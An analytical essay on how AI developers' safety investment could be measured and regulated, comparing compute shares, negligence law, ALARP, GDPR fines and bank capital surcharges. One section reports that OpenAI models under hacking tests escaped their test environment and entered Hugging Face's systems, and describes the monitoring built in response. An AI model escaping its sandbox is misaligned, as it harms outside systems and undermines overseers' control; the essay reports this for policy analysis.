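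Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company calls this estimate conservative for two reasons. Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the compute for safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs or outputs for danger.

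Counting mixed work as safety could greatly increase the reported share. If 10% of research compute went to projects that serve both purposes, including them would raise the safety share from 6% to 16%. Both figures are shares of research compute only, so safety's share of all compute is smaller. If research takes 60% of Anthropic's compute and serving customers takes the rest, the 6% becomes 3.6% of the total.

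The safety share measured over a single week can also be misleading. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in a normal week, six of them for safety. If it then starts a training run that needs another 50 units, the safety share falls to 4%. If it instead pauses 20 units of other research, the share rises to 7.5%, even though safety researchers have the same compute in each case. A yearly average would remove much of this noise.

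News reports disagree about what a second number in Anthropic's release, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, it is safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of all kinds. The two reports agree on the 6%.

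Anthropic also argues that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute understates the effort. This is plausible. Suppose Developer B spends $2.4 billion of its $3 billion research budget on compute and $600 million on staff. If safety research uses 6% of the compute and half of the staff, it costs $144 million plus $300 million, or 14.8% of the budget. To reach a third of the budget with the same staff, B would have to give safety 29% of its compute. A company with few safety researchers couldn't use this defence, so it would help if companies that publish a compute share also published a staff share.

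Some other figures in Anthropic's release concern safety work that is hard to express as a share of anything. The company's systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further checks, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. Doubling the number of records that people review might matter a lot for safety, but it would hardly change the company's use of compute.

Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check numbers like these, with access similar to that of its internal risk team. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety as one way to use such measurements. A government that wanted to require a fixed share would have a starting figure from one company, but it would first need a method that works for other companies.

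### The cost of monitoring at OpenAI

A 20% figure appeared again at OpenAI in August 2026, with a different meaning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for new safeguards. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then early tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

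OpenAI responded with much more monitoring, according to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

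OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between types of work. Inference means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its parameters. The requirement covers training by trial and error and evaluations in which models use tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as all use of Astra with tools. A level of capability therefore triggers the requirement, and the compute needed depends on how much work it covers.

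The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. Without that number, nobody can work out how much monitoring adds to the total. At a 20% overhead, monitoring adds 2% if the monitored inference makes up a tenth of the company's compute, and 10% if it makes up half. The article also reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring.

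The overhead is a poor measure of generosity, because much of this monitoring might have happened without any concern for the wider public. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw the response as ordinary self-interest, since models that break out of their environments expose a company to legal and security problems. Monitoring also differs from the alignment research that OpenAI promised to fund in 2023, which tries to prevent misalignment, while monitoring can detect a misaligned model's actions. Altman said that OpenAI had also moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research, but he gave no figure.

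OpenAI also gave up time by stopping some training for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. The delay may have been a bigger sacrifice than the monitoring, but safety's share of compute is a poor measure of it, because delay would only reduce the total compute used to calculate that share.

### Three percentages in one company

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon responded to the monitoring figure with "superalignment achieved", a joke about the matching percentages. A pledge, a measured share and an overhead are different quantities, and a hypothetical company shows how much they can differ. The company uses 1,000 units of compute in 2026, of which 700 go to research. It had 37 units in 2023, assuming its compute tripled every year. It monitors 150 units of inference.

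| Published figure | What it is a share of | Units | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of 20% | The 37 units of 2023 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| Measured share of 6% | The 700 units of research | 42 | 4.2% |
| Overhead of 20% | The 150 monitored units | 30 | 3.0% |

Here the 6% is more than five times as much compute as the pledged 20%. If the company later described its pledge as covering "AI safety", as OpenAI did in its letter to the senators, this year's monitoring alone would use four times the yearly amount, and the company could meet the pledge without giving any compute to alignment research.

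The three figures also change for different reasons. The pledge stays at 7.4 units until the company revises it. The measured share describes a past week and doesn't commit the company to anything for the next one. The overhead grows if the company does more of the work that requires monitoring, and shrinks if engineers find a way to monitor with less compute. If they cut it from 20% to 10% and the monitors catch just as much, the company is equally safe and uses half as much compute on monitoring, but it would score lower in a ranking of companies by safety share.

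### Counting papers and people

Outsiders who can't see how a company divides its compute can estimate what share of its publications is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this for 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. In the trends fitted to these estimates, the safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

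These trends are hard to interpret. A title is weak evidence of what a paper contains, and the analysis includes the caveat that a blog post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to a paper in an index. OpenAI's 59 posts span ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. The fall at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams have started to publish more.

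Counting publications probably overstates safety's share of a company's research, because companies have commercial reasons to hide research that makes their models more capable and fewer reasons to hide safety research. If a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 others, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 10 of the others, safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects.

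Counting safety staff avoids the publication problem, but it doesn't measure the resources those people have. In early 2024, a headcount would have included everyone on OpenAI's Superalignment team while executives were refusing the team's requests for compute. A headcount also reflects less of the research effort as AI takes over more of the work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If that continues, a company could double its safety research without hiring anyone, or keep all its safety researchers while its other research grows many times faster than theirs.

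## Duties that weigh risk against cost: negligence law, workplace safety and the GDPR

A rule can require a company to take whatever precautions its risks justify, without setting a fixed share to spend on safety. If engineers find a way to monitor with half the compute, the company spends less and still complies. This is the simplest form of the view that safety investment should scale with risk, and courts and regulators have applied versions of it for decades.

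These duties differ in how much a company must spend for a given reduction in risk. To compare them, suppose Developer A, with revenue of $40 billion, stores its users' conversations. Each year there is a 2% chance that a break-in exposes them and does $500 million of harm. A system that detects intruders would cost $12 million a year and lower the chance to 1%, so it would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year.

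### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew had handled the mooring lines carelessly, but the barge's own attendant was ashore and so could not call for help in time to save it. An appeal court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, proposed a rule with three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

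B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic and that someone was likely to be careless while moving barges in a hurry. He concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight working hours.

It makes sense to compare a precaution's cost with the expected harm it would prevent, rather than with the total expected harm. Developer A's total expected loss is $10 million a year, but the detection system would prevent only half of that, or $5 million. At $8 million, the system would cost less than the total expected loss but more than the harm it prevents. It actually costs $12 million, so A would not be negligent for going without it.

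Revenue plays no part in this calculation, so Developer C, with revenue of $300 million, would get the same answer if it held the same data and faced the same risk. The duty also changes without new legislation. If the price of the system fell to $4 million, or the likely harm tripled to $1.5 billion, a company that went without the system would become negligent.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roadways would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk, according to the extract in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. ALARP stands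 for "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which employers must reduce risks. The court added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows, in a passage reproduced in UKOPA's guide for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, turns the test into a formula. A company may refuse a measure if the measure's cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". The courts have never fixed this factor and HSE has no algorithm for it, but HSE's inspectors have rules of thumb. By these rules, the factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high risks to the public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) repeats these figures in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* and traces them to evidence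 that a former head of HSE gave at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

British safety law deals with injury and death, so for this comparison suppose that the $500 million is the value of injuries.

| Test | Most that A must spend to prevent $5 million of expected loss | Must A buy the $12 million system? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | $5 million | No |
| British law, low risk to the public (factor 2) | $10 million | No |
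| British law, risk to workers (factor 3) | $15 million | Yes |
| British law, high risk to the public (factor 10) | $50 million | Yes |

The result depends heavily on what a company may count as a cost. ONR lets a company include lost profit, for example from shutting down a power station to install safety equipment. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, published by HSE, explains that the company must subtract any savings, such as lower repair bills. HSE also discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future safety benefits at only 1.5%. Preventing an injury in 30 years is therefore valued at about 64% of preventing one today, compared with 36% at the higher rate.

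The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether a company can afford a safety measure, and it holds companies of every size to the same standard.

The multiplier is hard to justify in ordinary economic terms. According to the journal article *ALARP*, conventional cost-benefit analysis supports a safety measure only if it costs no more than it is worth, while some regulators read British law as requiring measures that cost much more. With a factor of 10, A might spend $50 million to prevent $5 million of harm, when the same money could prevent far more harm elsewhere.

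One argument for a multiplier is that the company usually does the calculation and has an interest in a low estimate. Suppose A's engineers estimate that the system lowers the risk by one percentage point, but the true figure is five, which makes the system worth $25 million a year. A would wrongly reject it under the Hand formula, and a factor of 3 or more would correct the mistake. If the true figure is only 0.2 points, A would waste $11 million a year by applying the same factor. Wasting money is the less serious mistake when the harm could kill many people, so a multiplier seems reasonable as long as companies estimate their own risks.

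Companies complain that they can't tell when they have done enough. The UK government's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* reports feedback from the nuclear industry that this uncertainty sometimes leads to disproportionately conservative decisions. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a UK review of nuclear regulation considered a fixed level at which a risk would be low enough, but preferred to rely on government directions about which risks are tolerable.

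In practice, few companies need the formula. ONR and HSE start from established good practice, and neither accepts a cost-benefit calculation alone as grounds for leaving a risk in place. Good practice means practice that meets the legal duty, and ONR does not normally ask for best practice.

ONR also limits how much risk a company may run, whatever it would cost to reduce that risk. If a company has done everything reasonably practicable and the risk is still unacceptable, ONR expects it to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative. Without this limit, a company could impose an enormous risk on the public simply because reducing it would be even more expensive.

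### The GDPR's unranked list

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that hold personal data to provide security "appropriate to the risk". They must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of what they do with the data, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people. Article 25 has nearly the same list for the related duty to build data protection into a system when designing it and while running it. Neither article ranks the items or gives a formula for weighing them, so nobody can work out from the text how much cost would outweigh a given risk.

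The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, explained how to apply the list in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023, case C-340/21). In 2019, the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from them was online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, one of whom sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, because the GDPR aims to reduce the risk of breaches and does not claim to eliminate it.

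A national court must first identify the risks of a breach, with their likelihood and severity, and then examine whether the organisation's measures were appropriate to those risks in light of the list. The organisation has some discretion, but the court must consider what the measures were and how well they worked in practice, not only what the organisation intended. The organisation must prove that its security was appropriate. An expert's report may help, but the court can't treat it as automatically decisive.

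The British Airways case shows how a regulator weighs cost. In 2018, an attacker used the stolen login of a supplier's employee to enter the airline's network, found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file and altered the airline's website so that it sent customers' card details to another site. The airline estimated that the breach affected 429,612 people. The *Penalty Notice* (2020) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examines each step of the attack and lists measures that would have prevented or limited it.

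The ICO found that the airline could have required a second proof of identity at login, or an equivalent, "without excessive cost". The airline's own policy already called for this. The Microsoft software it was already running included tools that would have kept the password out of the file. The ICO did not estimate the cost of these measures or the likelihood of an attack, and it hardly needed to, because the precautions were so cheap and well known.

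British Airways also argued that it had put substantial effort and resources into preparing for the GDPR. The ICO replied that none of this work had found the weaknesses the attacker used, although the airline could easily have fixed them. Under a fixed-share rule, the same spending would have counted towards compliance.

In a newer case, a 2023 attack on the outsourcing company Capita affected more than 6 million people. According to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements* (2025), Capita already knew about one of its weaknesses, which penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) had identified at least three times before the attack. Capita also took 58 hours to respond effectively to an alert, against its own target of one hour. According to Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security*, the ICO decided that cost and complexity did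 not excuse the delay.

If these cases are a guide, Developer A would probably have to buy the $12 million system if it were a mature product recommended in official guidance. The cost is only 0.03% of A's revenue, and the ICO expected British Airways to take the measures normal for an organisation of its scale. The same system would cost Developer C 4% of its revenue, so C could more plausibly argue that the cost was excessive. The GDPR can therefore be stricter than the Hand formula for a large company, and company size has some effect on a duty that depends mainly on risk.

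### Fines that follow turnover

Revenue matters much more for the penalty. Article 83 of the GDPR caps fines for breaching Article 32 at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, which also include a duty of security, the cap is €20 million or 4%. British Airways had a turnover of about £12.2 billion, so its maximum fine was about £490 million.

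In 2019, the ICO announced that it intended to fine the airline £183.39 million, about 1.5% of turnover (Orrick, *Exemplary and Record-Breaking*, 2020). The ICO had used a draft internal procedure that took turnover as a guide to the amount, and the airline objected that this had no basis in the statute. In its final decision, the ICO still considered turnover relevant but set a starting figure of £30 million based on the seriousness of the breach and the company's size. It then took off 20% for mitigating factors, such as promptly informing customers, and another £4 million because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The airline paid £20 million, or 0.16% of turnover.

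Whether fines of this size give a company a reason to buy precautions is doubtful. Suppose a regulator fines Developer A only after a break-in. The detection system lowers the yearly chance of one by a percentage point, so it saves A one percent of the fine each year on average:

| Fine on Developer A | Amount | Expected yearly saving from the system |
|---|---|---|
| The GDPR maximum, 4% of turnover | $1.6 billion | $16 million |
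| British Airways' proposed fine, 1.5% | $600 million | $6 million |
| British Airways' actual fine, 0.16% | $65 million | $0.65 million |

Only the maximum fine would make the $12 million system pay for itself. Lost customers and compensation claims would add to A's reasons for buying it. If all 6 million people in the Bulgarian case had won €510 each, the agency would have owed about €3 billion. Only several hundred of them sued.

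Actual fines don't track the number of victims closely either. British Airways paid about £47 for each person affected, while Capita paid a little over £2. Capita's fine was £14 million, down from the £45 million the ICO first proposed, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The comparison is rough, because the stolen data differed and Capita agreed to a settlement.

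The EU's AI Act also ties its maximum fines to turnover. The cap for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of turnover, which is lower than the GDPR's upper cap, but the cap for uses of AI that the Act bans is €35 million or 7%.

A cap based on turnover makes sense for deterring large companies, since a €15 million fine would mean little to a company with $40 billion in revenue. But it doesn't help deter a company with little revenue. Developer A could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. Developers B and C could face at most €15 million each, assuming the Act covers a model like B's that only the developer's own staff use. That maximum is roughly half a percent of B's research budget for one year.

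### Proportionality as a limit on regulators

The duties so far set a minimum for companies. EU law also has a principle of proportionality, which limits how much safety work a regulator may demand. A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it achieves a legitimate aim to at least some minimum degree, necessary if nothing less burdensome would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

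In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this test to the evaluations that the AI Act requires of the most advanced general-purpose models. Several of them work at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they write in a personal capacity. They treat the benefit of an evaluation as the information it gives about a risk. To be suitable, an evaluation should be realistic, relevant to the risk, rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect changes in what a model can do. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.

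Their worked example concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

| Test | What the model faces | Burden | What the result tells a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code segments with planted flaws, which the model sees directly | Low | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
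| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks, closer to how security experts work | Higher, with several systems to set up | Shows at which stages a model fails |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, under highly realistic conditions | Apparently the highest | More precise and statistically reliable |

All three can pass the necessity test, because each can provide a level of information that the other two don't provide more cheaply. A fourth test that cost as much as CyberGym and revealed no more than BountyBench would fail it. For the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first and, if there are signs of higher risk, move to the more demanding tests until it is confident in the estimate. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to succeed at the real one.

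This approach mostly saves money for developers of weaker models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 would presumably pass the cheap test, so their developer would still have to run the expensive ones. That seems fair, since the burden rises with the evidence of danger.

The method is less helpful for deciding how much to demand in total. The necessity test removes wasteful evaluations, but it can't determine whether a regulator should stop at BountyBench or insist on CyberGym. Mougan and colleagues call this weighing an open challenge that needs a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", and they give no cost figures for any of the three tests.

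Mougan and colleagues also think the burden depends on a company's size and capacity, while ONR takes the opposite position. A $3 million evaluation would cost Developer C 1% of its revenue and A less than 0.01%. A regulator that followed Mougan and colleagues might ask less of C, while one that followed ONR would treat them alike. ONR's position is more convincing for severe risks, because a stolen or misused model does the same damage whether its developer is rich or poor. C also publishes its weights and can't recall them, which is a reason for more testing before release. Mougan and colleagues' approach could account for this, since they would also consider how a company releases its model. They would consider whether its constraints are self-inflicted too, so a developer that raised billions but hired only two safety researchers would have a weak case for leniency.

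### If the whole industry lags behind

A standard that refers to the state of the art or to good practice may let an industry set its own duties. If no AI company takes a certain precaution, each can argue that leaving it out is normal practice.

Courts decided long ago that following common industry practice does not rule out negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Hand, who later wrote the barge formula, still held the owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

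Data protection law works similarly. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, an adviser to the EU court in the Bulgarian case took "state of the art" to mean what is reasonably possible at the time. That can be well ahead of common practice. British Airways suggested that airlines should not have to meet the same security standards as other industries, but the ICO disagreed. In the Capita case, as Ropes & Gray explain, the ICO took the state of the art from government guidance, Microsoft's advice and international security standards, so Capita could not have defended itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless.

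Standards based on practice can also become too strict. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Britain lowered its target radiation doses for the nuclear industry in 2006 because average doses had been falling, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. A company that does better than the standard requires may therefore make it stricter for every company, including itself.

Some AI risks have no mature precaution. British Airways could have used tools that security experts had recommended for years, but nobody sells a comparable product that reliably prevents an AI system from pursuing goals its developer did not intend. If the duty covers only available safeguards, a developer could use all of them and still release a very dangerous model.

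The duty requires more if delay counts as a precaution, which the Hand formula allows. Suppose that postponing a release by six months costs a developer $2 billion in profit and gives it time to remove a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The delay prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. The developer may go ahead under the Hand formula, but would have to wait under a disproportion factor of 10. ONR's limit on unacceptable risk could rule out the release however much the delay cost.

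### Sums without probabilities

All of these calculations use probabilities that I have simply invented, and for the worst AI risks nobody has better ones.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $10 billion. Experts' estimates of how much it reduces the yearly chance of that disaster might vary from one in a million to one in 1,000. The safeguard would then be worth between $10,000 and $10 million a year, so a company could justify either buying it or refusing it.

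A regulator doesn't always need the exact probability. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the safeguard, here one in 10,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, it falls to one in 100,000. The regulator only has to judge whether the true reduction is above or below that figure. This is often easy for cheap precautions against large losses, as it was with British Airways. HSE also recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which a company varies its uncertain assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

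When a precaution is expensive, the outcome may depend on who has to prove the case. In a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to show that the precaution was worth taking, so the company tends to win if nobody knows the probability of harm. Under British safety law and the GDPR, the company has to justify what it did, so the same ignorance counts against it. British Airways, for example, had relied on an old risk assessment to depart from its own login policy but could not produce a copy, so the ICO could not tell whether the airline had considered the risk at all. Placing the burden of proof on the company also gives it a reason to learn more about the risk, which AI developers are much better placed to do than their potential victims.

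No developer can prove that a new kind of model is safe, so a regulator that insisted on proof could demand almost any precaution. Mougan and colleagues propose stepwise testing, which is a reasonable compromise. Where no risk estimate exists, they would start with early indicators, such as how a developer trained a model and how many people it could reach, and ask for more evidence only if the results are worrying or unclear.

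Even a correct calculation may not change what a company does. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss was $100 million a year for the world but at most $5 million for the company. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $40 million a year, the Hand formula would require it, but the company might prefer to break the law and risk bankruptcy. Inspecting companies before anything goes wrong, as ONR does, reduces this problem. Bank and insurance regulators go further and make companies hold money to cover possible losses.

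## Capital and insurance requirements that rise with risk

A capital or insurance rule requires a company to hold money or buy insurance in proportion to the losses it could cause, so the company pays for its risk every year even if nothing goes wrong. The rule leaves the choice of precautions to the company, whereas under the Hand formula a court asks whether the company skipped a precaution that was worth its cost.

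A bank's capital is mostly money from shareholders, which the bank never has to repay. If shareholders provide $8 of every $100 that a bank lends and depositors provide the other $92, the bank can lose $8 before depositors are at risk.

### Risk-weighted assets

The Basic Indicator Approach tied capital for fraud and system failures to a bank's income. For bad loans, which are a much larger risk at most banks, the Basel rules use the assets themselves. Each type of asset has a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to at least 8% of the weighted total. Here is an invented bank, with weights like those in the standard US rules:

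| Asset | Amount ($ billion) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank needs $4.8 billion of capital, which is 8% of its $60 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it sells the bonds and lends the $20 billion to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to $80 billion and it needs $6.4 billion of capital, although it is no larger.

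The weights are policy decisions, and regulators revise them. A March 2026 US proposal would lower the weight on corporate loans to 95% for many banks, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026). The hypothetical bank would then need $160 million less capital for the same loans.

### The worst year in 200

Solvency II, which replaced the EU's premium-based Solvency I in 2016, starts from a target instead of a table of weights. An insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If it simulates 10,000 possible years and ranks them by loss, its requirement is roughly the loss in the 50th-worst year. An insurer that falls below the requirement must send its supervisor a recovery plan within two months.

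Insurers can calculate their capital requirement with a standard formula or, with approval, their own model. The standard formula lowers the total when risks rarely cause losses at the same time. If an insurer needs €3 billion for investment losses and €4 billion for claims, and the formula assumes a correlation of 0.25 between them, the combined requirement is √(3² + 4² + 2 × 0.25 × 3 × 4), or about €5.6 billion instead of €7 billion.

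This approach has a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because the losses in the 49 worst simulated years don't affect the requirement. If an insurer took on a one in 10,000 chance of losing €1 trillion, the new risk would add one terrible year to the simulation, and the insurer's capital requirement would hardly change. The target protects policyholders in nearly every year, but it gives the insurer almost no reason to care how bad the remaining years are.

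### Sizing capital by the damage of a failure

When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, most of the damage fell on people who had never dealt with it. A 2015 rule from US bank regulators requires the eight US banks whose failure would do the most damage, known as global systemically important banks (GSIBs), to hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The Federal Reserve's white paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains the "expected impact" method used to set the surcharge. The surcharge is the closest existing requirement to basing a company's safety investment on the harm it could do to outsiders.

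The method starts from the expected loss to the financial system, which is the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the damage if it does. The aim is for each of the eight banks to impose no more expected loss than a reference bank, one that is large but not quite large enough to need a surcharge:

P(bank) × D(bank) = P(reference) × D(reference)

If a bank's failure would do twice as much damage, its probability of failure has to be half as large. The next step is to find how much capital that takes. The Federal Reserve collected the yearly returns of the 50 largest US banks from 1987 to 2014, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5%. On that curve, the probability of a loss falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) each time the loss grows by 2.18 percentage points. A bank fails when losses use up its capital, so its probability of failure at a capital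 ratio of k percent is

P(k) = C × e^(−k/2.18)

where C is a constant. The reference bank holds k percent and the larger bank holds k plus a surcharge of s. Putting both into the first equation cancels C and k, and leaves

s = 2.18 × ln(D(bank) / D(reference))

Each doubling of the damage therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points of capital. Because C and k cancel, the regulator only needs to know how quickly extra capital reduces a bank's probability of failure, not the probability itself.

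Nobody can measure the damage directly, so the Federal Reserve uses a score based on a bank's size, complexity, links to other financial companies, activity abroad and reliance on short-term borrowing from investors. It gave the reference bank a score of 100. With its 2015 estimates of the scores, the formula gives these surcharges:

| Bank | Score | Surcharge from the formula | Surcharge under the rule's bands |
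|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 857 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 585 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Wells Fargo | 352 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 213 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The actual rule groups scores into bands so that small changes don't alter a bank's surcharge. If the hypothetical bank with $60 billion of risk-weighted assets had JPMorgan's surcharge of 4.5%, it would need another $2.7 billion of capital.

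The choice of reference bank matters more than anything else in the formula. JPMorgan scored 473 under a second scoring method, which follows the international rules. The formula gives it a surcharge of 11.0% if the reference is a bank with $50 billion in assets, which scores about 3, but only 2.8% with the reference score of 130 that the Federal Reserve chose for this method. Both choices are defensible readings of the law. The method can make the largest banks as safe for the public as the reference bank, but someone has to decide which bank is safe enough to be the reference.

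The Federal Reserve lists several reasons why the surcharges may be too low. Its method assumes that damage rises in proportion to the score, but damage probably rises faster. The data exclude losses that government rescues prevented in 2008, and a bank that fails drops out of the sample before its worst quarter. Very large losses are also rare, so the curve is least certain for the losses that matter most. However, regulations introduced after the crisis may have made large losses less likely than the data suggest. Jiron, Passmore and Werman propose a better-grounded curve and a statistical way to choose the reference bank in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*.

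The central bank also considered a full cost-benefit analysis, which would raise each bank's capital until the extra cost to society equalled the extra benefit. It decided this would require more precision than anyone could attain for individual banks. The expected impact method is cruder but needs fewer estimates.

A formula also gives companies something specific to argue about. The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the largest US banks, argued that later rules on debt had made its members 30% less likely to fail and their failures 10% less damaging. If that is right, the formula would lower every surcharge by about one percentage point. The group has an obvious interest in lower surcharges, but a regulator can at least ask for evidence for both figures.

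The same method would apply easily to Developer B, which has the strongest model and no revenue. If a regulator judged that a failure of B's safeguards would do 40 times as much damage as a failure at a reference developer whose risk the public accepts, B would have to make such a failure 40 times less likely. A bank regulator can convert this kind of target into an amount of capital because it has 28 years of data on bank losses. Nobody has comparable data on how much another $100 million of testing or monitoring lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an AI regulator could set the target but couldn't say how much B would need to spend to meet it.

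### Revising the surcharge in 2026

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed several changes to the surcharge. The first addresses inflation and economic growth, which raise the score because most of it depends on dollar amounts. The eight banks' combined score rose 18% from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, while their score under the international method, which compares banks with one another, fell 3%. The proposal would divide most of the score's coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for growth in the US economy. If a bank's whole score were divided by 1.2 and the reference stayed the same, the formula would lower its surcharge by 0.4 percentage points.

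The Federal Reserve's second proposed change would replace some year-end figures with averages over the year. Banks currently report these figures as of 31 December, which gives them a reason to shrink certain activities for a few days beforehand. AI companies could similarly increase their safety work for a short time if a rule measured it over a brief period known in advance, such as a single week like the one in July that Anthropic's figure covers.

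Banks disagree about a third change, which would stop dividing a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns. These last two banks have large loan books, so they presumably benefit from dividing by risk-weighted assets.

For now, US surcharges exceed the international ones at six banks, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that the central bank expected to finalise both the surcharge and the wider capital rules shortly (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). The whole package is expected to reduce capital in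 the banking system modestly (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*).

### How banks understated their risk

From 2007, Basel II let large banks make their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, and lower estimates reduced the capital they had to hold. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models, but some banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

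The best evidence on what happened comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the central bank's records of individual loans up to 2012. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same company could therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold.

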